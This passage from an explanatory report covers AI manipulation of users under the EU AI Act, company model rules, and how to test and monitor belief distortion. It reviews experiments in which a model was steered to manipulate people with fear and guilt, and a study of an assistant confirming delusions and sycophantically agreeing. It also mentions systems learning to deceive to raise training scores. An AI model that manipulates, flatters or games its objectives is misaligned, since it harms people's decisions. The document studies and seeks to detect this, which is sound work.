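3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
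4. The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission interprets material distortion as a substantial loss of the ability to decide for oneself, beyond the effect of lawful persuasion. Authorities normally assess the effect on the average member of the group a system targets, but they can assess the effect on a particular person if the system tailors its influence to individuals. A system can fall under the ban even if nobody intended the distortion, for example if it learned to deceive because deception improved its training score, so the training objectives discussed earlier are legally relevant. If the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions, the system should not count as using manipulative techniques.

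Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the combined conditions as a high threshold with some highly subjective elements.

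Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law. Its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes them as non-binding and states that authoritative interpretation is up to the EU's Court of Justice.

In 2023, the European Parliament proposed exempting subliminal techniques from the EU AI Act's ban when they are used for approved therapies with specific informed consent. Franklin and colleagues warned that Europe's medicines agency didn't regulate digital therapies. The adopted ban has no such exemption, but under recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, it should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation, that meets medical standards, for example by obtaining explicit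 consent.

An amendment in July 2026 did not change these tests of manipulation, but it added two prohibitions to Article 5. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the prohibitions have applied since 2 December. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes them as a response to AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented, and to child sexual abuse material.

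Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system or seeing a deepfake, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated content. Those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

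The Act's definition of a deepfake includes objects and places as well as people, so an AI-generated table that passes for a real one in a headset could need a label. But the European policy organisation interface argues in its *Position Statement* that disclosure alone doesn't protect people sufficiently. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites evidence that AI labels can even deepen users' trust. Telling a patient that her coach is an AI also doesn't tell her which of her beliefs it is trying to change.

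### What AI companies' own rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for their models that apply whether or not significant harm results. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, prohibits lies, including white lies, and false impressions created through selective emphasis or technically true statements. It permits influence through evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. Companies that build products on Claude can keep their instructions confidential and limit what it discusses, but they may not have it manipulate users against the users' own interests.

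In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs models not to mislead users or steer them toward an agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or emphasising some of them selectively. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* instead sets out which dangerous capabilities the company monitors. In September 2025, the company added harmful manipulation to these capabilities, focusing on models powerful enough to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale.

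These rules describe how companies want their models to behave, but they don't guarantee that the models will comply. They also don't apply to much of an ordinary app. A developer can multiply a step count by 0.6 with one line of code, and an honest language model in the same app might not detect that the figure was false.

### The tilt line and the covert coach

The exaggerated tilt line would almost certainly be lawful under Article 5 in a game. It shows a false angle but is meant to improve the player's judgement, and crashing a virtual spacecraft harms nobody. The risk is greater if a company uses the same display in a real vehicle, because a driver who already reads tilt correctly could overcorrect and crash.

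Under the companies' rules, a language model could explain or adjust the line, but if a player asked whether the line was accurate, the model could not say that it was. A label and advance consent would remove that problem.

Suppose a physiotherapy app is labelled a neutral progress record but selects which sessions to show so that patients keep exercising. As in the recovery statistics case, the selection keeps one patient exercising although her sessions have only a 0.3 chance of working. The app probably meets the first three conditions of Article 5, because it misleads her about the benefits of exercising and she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.

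Whether the ban applies then depends on the harm. If she only has sore muscles for a few weeks, it probably doesn't. If the exercises are worsening a torn tendon, or she delays an operation she needs, it might. The European Commission gives a similar example, a well-being chatbot that pushes people into excessive exercise and causes a heart attack. The company therefore has to consider which patients its messages could injure, not just whether the average patient benefits.

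If the true chance is 0.5, continuing is good for her and the ban is unlikely to apply, but she still hasn't consented to the deception. Other laws have lower thresholds. EU consumer law can treat even accurate information as misleading if its presentation is likely to change an average customer's decision, such as whether to renew a subscription. Data protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that regulators regard manipulative design as a breach of that duty. Krook doubts that the AI Act will prevent harm that builds up over many seemingly insignificant conversations, which is how a coach would usually influence someone.

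Both companies' rules would forbid a language model from making this selection, whether the true chance is 0.3 or 0.5. The app could instead tell patients when they sign up that it is designed to encourage exercise, show them every session, and let them turn the encouragement off. The company would then have to accept that some patients whose chance is 0.3 would see the full record and quit.

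## Testing and monitoring the effects on people

A physiotherapy app can show patients every session, tell them what it changes, and still leave them with false beliefs. Suppose it serves two groups of equal size, and every patient has three steps to go. A session has a 0.3 chance of working in one group and a 0.5 chance in the other, but all the patients start out believing the chance is 0.4. One version of the app gives each patient the correct figure for her group, while another has a fault that swaps the two figures.

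| | Average belief | Average error | Who continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 0.4 | 0.1 | Nobody |
| Right figures | 0.4 | 0 | The half who benefit from exercising |
| Swapped figures | 0.4 | 0.2 | The half who would be better off stopping |

The average belief never changes, and half of the patients continue with either version of the app. A company that tracked only those two numbers would see no difference between an app that works and one that harms everyone who follows it. To tell them apart, the company has to compare each patient's belief with the best estimate for patients like her.

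### Four things to measure

| What to measure | How | What it can miss by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of beliefs | Ask before, soon after and some weeks later, and compare the answers with an estimate the app didn't produce | Whether the person is any better off |
| Behaviour | Record what people do, not what they intend to do | Whether the change is good for them |
| Endorsement or regret | Ask once they know how things turned out and what the system changed | False beliefs they still hold |
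| Performance without the system | Switch it off and test them | Harm that happened while it was on |

Each measurement needs a randomly chosen comparison group, because patients' beliefs also change as they recover. The questions' wording should vary too, so that a patient doesn't just repeat the app's figure. A later question could be how many of her next ten sessions she expects to help.

### Switching the system off

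People can perform better while using a system but worse once they lose access to it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and others with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised performance in maths practice by 48%, but the students given that access then did 17% worse than the comparison group in an exam without GPT-4.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar reversal within 15 minutes. One group of adults worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, and another group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped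 11%.

Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers excluded people. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with an assistant supplying answers were unlikely to score that low. This removed 43 of 163 people from the comparison group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so more weak students stayed in the AI group. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people using a test taken before anyone had help. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still significant, but the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A designer should decide whom to exclude using only information from before the intervention.

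In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. People chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain the gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting instant answers teaches people to expect them. If so, the assistant had changed what people expected effort to achieve, but the researchers didn't measure that belief.

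### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues measured how far a language model could move people's beliefs and behaviour. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Each person first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy, how they would split money between two funds, or which of two supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

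- **Steered.** They chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push one side using manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
- **Unsteered.** They chatted with the same model, which had the same hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- **Control.** They read cards that argued for one side, without any AI.

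Afterwards, people gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The table shows how many of those who had started on the other side switched. The figures in brackets are odds ratios, which compare the odds of switching with the odds in the control group.

| | Steered | Unsteered | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% (2.10) | 46% (1.83) | 31% |
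| Finance | 65% (3.44) | 62% (3.05) | 35% |
| Health | 55% (1.42) | 41% (0.79) | 46% |

Behaviour changed less than beliefs. In finance, 62% of the steered group and 60% of the unsteered group staked bonus money on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of the control group. About 40% of people in both policy chat groups signed a petition, compared with 34% of the control group, but the difference in donations was not significant. In health, neither chat group acted significantly more often than the control group.

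Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check the policy conversations for cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of the steered model's responses and 8.8% of the unsteered model's. Yet the two groups of people didn't differ significantly in how many changed their minds or acted. People were less likely to move toward the model's side in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely when the model maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting.

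A low count of manipulative cues is poor evidence that a system has little influence. For example, showing a patient selective recovery statistics can keep them exercising without any appeal to guilt. A high count matters even if the cues don't work, because a failed guilt trip is still an attempt to manipulate someone. The counts are also uncertain. The model that checks for cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched people's judgements only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult ones.

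Satisfaction ratings were no better at revealing the steering. In the policy experiments, people rated the steered model 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and the unsteered one 4.25. In the health experiments, they rated the steered model as more helpful (3.16 against 2.71), even though it had been instructed to manipulate them. Ratings of how balanced the model was worked slightly better in the policy experiments, where the steered model scored 3.50 and the unsteered one 3.70.

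The experiments don't show whether anyone's beliefs became less accurate, because Akbulut and colleagues measured movement toward an assigned side, and the funds and supplements were fictitious. They also used one-sided cards as the comparison rather than neutral information. The health cards were written as user reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may be why the unsteered model did no better than the cards.

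The unsteered model also had something to promote, so its 8.8% is not the rate for an ordinary assistant. A closer estimate comes from simulated conversations, where a version instructed only to help the user decide produced cues in 1.9% of responses. However, the steered model's rate with simulated users was 64.5%, about twice its rate with real people. Simulated users may be good enough for comparing two versions of an app, but they are a poor guide to how often real patients will encounter a problem.

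Results also differed between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 were significant. A company that tests its app in one country can't assume the same effects in another.

### What 1.5 million conversations contain

Experiments can't show how often people come away from ordinary conversations with false beliefs. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

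- **Reality distortion.** The conversation could give the user false beliefs about the world. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.
- **Value judgement distortion.** The user leaves moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In severe cases, the user does this systematically.
- **Action distortion.** The user leaves personal decisions or actions to Claude, such as what to write to a relative. In severe cases, this extends to many parts of the user's life.

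Only reality distortion directly concerns the user's perceived model. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a mild case of reality distortion, an AI might fail to correct a wrong statistic. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 5% of conversations about health and wellness and 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Although severe cases are rare, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

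Claude seldom invented facts in the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. More often, it agreed too readily with what the user already thought, most commonly about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Fact-checking would catch little of this, because nobody can look up, for example, whether a colleague is plotting against the user.

About 1 in 2,100 conversations showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies, then ended relationships, moved home or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret. In about 1 in 5,600 conversations, users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values. Many had sent a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it.

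Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had acted on false beliefs. The share was below average where users had acted against their values, but this is partly true by definition, because the researchers used regret as one sign of such cases.

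Asking people what they regret can identify a message they wish they hadn't sent, but not a false belief they still hold. The designer of a physiotherapy app should therefore show a patient the full record before asking whether she is glad she continued.

Training on such ratings could reward distortion, though the evidence is mixed. Sharma and colleagues used an Anthropic preference model, which predicts which responses people will prefer, to pick the best of several responses to each of 360 test prompts. The chosen responses were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest.

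### What conversation records cannot show

Sharma and colleagues couldn't observe what would have happened without Claude. Someone who believed a conspiracy theory after a long conversation may have believed it just as firmly beforehand, or might have found agreement on an internet forum instead. The study can therefore show that such conversations happen, but not how much false belief they cause.

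It also looked at each conversation separately. A user who acted on bad advice and never came back to mention it would not be counted as having acted, so the true rate is probably higher. The ratings also contain errors. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and by this standard a rating of "moderate" matches one of "severe".

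Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may have contributed, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users may also have had fewer basic failures to complain about, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations.

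A company can get better evidence by giving a new version to a random half of its users and asking both halves about their beliefs some weeks later. If the halves differ only in the version they used, the version probably caused any difference in the accuracy of their beliefs.

### Biases that grow with repeated use

A test after one conversation can miss an effect that builds up. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified the sets as "more sad" 65% of the time.

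Another 50 people then judged 300 sets. After each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers to each set gradually became more biased, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased.

The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3% bias added, it reproduced the 3% bias, but when they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every set as sad. An app trained on patients' unreliable reports of their own progress could exaggerate a slight pessimism in the same way.

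In one task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right. Over five blocks with an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high, people's estimates drifted upward by 5 points on average. With an accurate algorithm, people's average error fell by 3.6 points. In a version where everyone used both algorithms, people thought the accurate one had influenced them more, though the measured influence was about equal. So asking users how much an app has influenced them is a poor way to detect a bias they have picked up from it.

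These experiments went through the loop only once, from people to a network and then to new people. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so they didn't show errors growing with each cycle. They also didn't test whether the bias lasted.

Later theoretical work has extended the idea to conversation. Dohnány et al. propose that chatbots and vulnerable users can strengthen each other's false beliefs, and *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) suggests that people may grow more confident without learning anything new. Experiments have examined sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a study by Cheng and others in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a conflict and more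 trusting of the AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) draws on 12 sessions over three weeks. Neither result concerns the accuracy of beliefs about a task.

In the shoulder example, confidence could grow without new evidence. Suppose two of a patient's first ten sessions worked, and then three of the next four. She should put her chance at 5 in 14, or 0.36, and stop. If her app brings up those last four sessions in three separate conversations and she counts them as new each time, she gets 11 in 22, or 0.5, and carries on. Every message is true, so a reviewer who read any one conversation would find nothing wrong. To detect the error, the designer would have to follow the same patient over time and compare her estimate with her actual record.

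### How many conversations to check

Reviewers who read a few hundred conversations will probably miss a rare problem. If one conversation in 1,000 is severe, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is $0.999^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewers need

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

or about 3,000 conversations. With 300, they would have only a 26% chance. A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate. At the severe rates in the Claude study, reviewers would need about 3,900 conversations to find a case of reality distortion and 18,000 to find one of action distortion.

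The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every severe case. Sharma and colleagues first filtered out irrelevant conversations, and their filter kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs. If a company's filter kept 90% of severe cases, the company would need a sample of about 3,330 conversations instead of 3,000. The calculation also assumes that the conversations are independent, so 3,000 from a hundred heavy users would not be enough.

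A few severe cases give only a rough estimate of how often such cases occur. If 3,000 conversations contain three severe cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had doubled the rate from 1 to 2 per 1,000, a company would need about 23,500 conversations from before the update and as many from after it.

Reviewers can save work by looking where problems are likely. If 1 in 200 conversations about pain is a severe case, reviewing about 600 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reviewers should still check a smaller random sample of everything else, since they may be wrong about where the problems are.

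### When to stop

A company should write its stopping rules before the trial and give the power to apply them to someone whose pay doesn't depend on attendance. If it decides what counts as failure after seeing the results, it will be tempted to excuse bad ones, especially if attendance has risen. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| What happens | What to do |
|---|---|
| A patient injures herself or delays care she needs after acting on a false belief the app encouraged | Switch the intervention off for everyone until an independent reviewer finds the cause |
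| Patients' beliefs are less accurate than the comparison group's, overall or in any group named in advance | Stop the intervention, whatever has happened to attendance |
| Patients manage worse without the app than people who never had it | Enrol nobody new, and reduce the help gradually for existing users |
| More than one patient in ten says she would have refused, once she knows what the app changed | Stop, and ask for consent again before any restart |
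| Reviewers find seven severe conversations in a random sample of 3,000 | Return to the previous version and investigate |
| Beliefs become accurate but behaviour stays the same | End the messages, and check for pain, cost or a good reason to quit |

The threshold of seven is a compromise between missing a real increase and raising a false alarm. If the usual rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 will contain seven or more severe cases only about 3% of the time. If the rate has tripled, the sample will contain that many about 79% of the time. A threshold of five would catch a tripled rate about 95% of the time, but would also cause a false alarm in about 18% of samples when the rate hasn't changed.

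Frequent checks also cause false alarms. Twelve weekly tests on separate groups of patients, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of producing at least one. Lowering the chance for each test to about 0.4% keeps the total below 5%, but real problems then take longer to detect. When testing for inaccurate beliefs, a company may prefer to accept more false alarms, because a needless pause usually does patients little harm. After a serious injury, the company should stop the intervention without waiting for a statistical test.

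Stopping can also cause harm if patients have come to rely on the app. The company should have a plain version ready that shows accurate measurements and the full list of exercises. The company should also tell patients which of their beliefs may be wrong, because switching off a false display doesn't correct what they learned from it.
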